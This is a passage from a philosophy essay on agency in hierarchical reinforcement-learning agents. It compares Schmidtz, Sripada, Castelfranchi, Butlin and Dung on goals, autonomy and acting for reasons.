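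Sorg's simulated bird, which ate far more worms when its reward was mostly for variety, fits another of Schmidtz's examples. Someone might be healthier if she ate broccoli for the taste and not for her health. She would then have a reason to acquire eating for taste as a final end, but only while she still wanted to be healthy. Similarly, the bird's reward for variety is worth having only while someone wants the bird to eat worms. The researchers, not the bird, also compared the rewards and picked one.

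Schmidtz uses maieutic ends to answer the regress. A person starts with an unchosen end, such as survival. Having things to live for strengthens her will to survive, so she has a reason to find some. Once she has a career and people she loves, survival becomes valuable as a means to them. Her ends now justify one another, and survival is no longer simply given. He compares the starting point to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind, rather than to the foundation of a building.

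A critic could object that a circle of ends can be complete and still be bad, since someone who began with a taste for cruelty might also build a life whose parts support one another. Schmidtz's answer shows that a person's later ends needn't depend on the end she started with. It doesn't show that she would have reached good ends from any start, which is closer to Sripada's worry.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the task reward that started the learning keeps correcting the high-level policy for as long as the agent learns. To build an agent more like Kate, a designer could give it a penalty of 0.1 on every step on which it has no settled goal. Once the agent adopted a goal, the penalty would stop, and only the reward for that goal would train the agent. The penalty would return if the agent gave the goal up. None of the agents in the table works like this.

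The design has two weaknesses. First, any goal would remove the penalty, so the agent would have no reason to adopt one over another. People can choose between goals using other ends they did not choose, such as wanting to survive and to be good at what they do, and the agent would need something similar. Second, one could still write the penalty and the adopted reward as a single fixed reward function, with the current goal as part of the state. Sripada would presumably regard that function as the agent's real standard. He treats some human attachments this way. A boy may come to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because he watched them with his father and friends. The team then becomes a source of reward, but on Sripada's account the boy's innate liking for companionship and athletic skill directed the process.

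On one view, an agent lives by the standard that explains how it came to have its goals, so the boy and the redesigned agent both still live by their first standard. On the other, a standard has to affect what the agent does now, and both may have stopped living by their first one. The second view seems more plausible for the boy, who might stay loyal to the team long after he stopped watching with anyone, and it should then hold for the agent too. But even on this view, an agent still being trained on its task reward lives by that reward, because the reward still affects what it does.

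### Three accounts of artificial agency

Philosophers and computer scientists who ask whether artificial systems are agents have set different requirements, and a hierarchical agent meets some of them.

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and whatever it is autonomous from, which can be the environment or other agents. He divides autonomy from other agents into executive autonomy, which roughly concerns how an agent does something, and motivational autonomy, which roughly concerns which goals it has. The relation can differ at each level of a hierarchy. HIRO's worker has executive autonomy from the manager because it works out the joint movements itself, but it has no motivational autonomy because it trains to reach whatever target the manager sets. The whole system has executive autonomy from its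 designers over both movements and targets, but no motivational autonomy over the task reward.

Castelfranchi thinks an agent keeps control of its goals if it adopts other agents' goals only out of self-interest. The workers in Dayan and Hinton's feudal design have no basis for refusing their manager's goals, even though obeying might look self-interested, because the manager's reward for obeying is the only reward they get. Castelfranchi's account also explains why it might matter that Alice set the agent's reward on purpose, whereas nobody designed people's first desires. An agent can depend on its designer for its goals in a way that people don't depend on evolution, because the designer is another agent with her own goals. Parents and teachers also try to shape what children want, though, so people differ from the agent only in degree.

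Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead with a model of the environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. He argues that the latter represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. An agent that plans with models of "fetch key", "open door" and "reach treasure" would qualify, because it represents that fetching the key leads to having it, which makes the door worth going to. The option-critic has only stored values, so it would have minimal agency but wouldn't count as acting for reasons. Director learns a world model but uses it for training, and its manager doesn't search ahead when it picks a target, so it wouldn't clearly qualify either.

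The phrase "given their goals" limits the conclusion. A planning agent can have a reason to fetch the key, but that reason depends on its goal of getting the treasure, and nothing in Butlin's argument gives it a reason to want the treasure. Aristotle's doctor similarly deliberates about how to heal, but not about whether to. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives a stricter account, in which the essential property of any agent is the ability to model the outcomes of its actions. On that view, the option-critic would apparently not be an agent.

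Dung argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that agency has five dimensions, and that a system can have more agency in one respect and less in another. Two hierarchical agents illustrate this. One plans with learned models of options that its designers wrote, and the other is the option-critic.

| Dimension | Planner with hand-given options | Option-critic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High, because it calculates what each option leads to | Minimal, because it relies on stored values |
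| Autonomy | Lower, because designers wrote its options | Higher, because it learned its options |
| Efficacy | Low, because it acts only in a simulation | Low, for the same reason |
| Planning | Looks several options ahead | Learns to act for later reward |
| Intentionality | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Dung holds that a highly autonomous system must be able to develop new goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it. He means goals in a minimal sense, those that help an observer predict what the system will do. His example is cats, which acquire new preferences during their lives. By this definition, Director's learned targets could count as new goals, and OaK's subtasks would count if OaK worked. Dung doesn't require the system to choose the standard behind its new goals, so a fixed reward doesn't rule out a high degree of autonomy.

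Dung is more demanding about intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. He thinks Butlin describes only a high degree of goal-directedness. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify. The planner in the building represents that the key leads to the treasure and that the treasure is worth 1. It can revise the first when the lock changes, but it can revise the second only if the reward itself changes, because it cannot consider whether a reward of 1 is a good reason to want the treasure.
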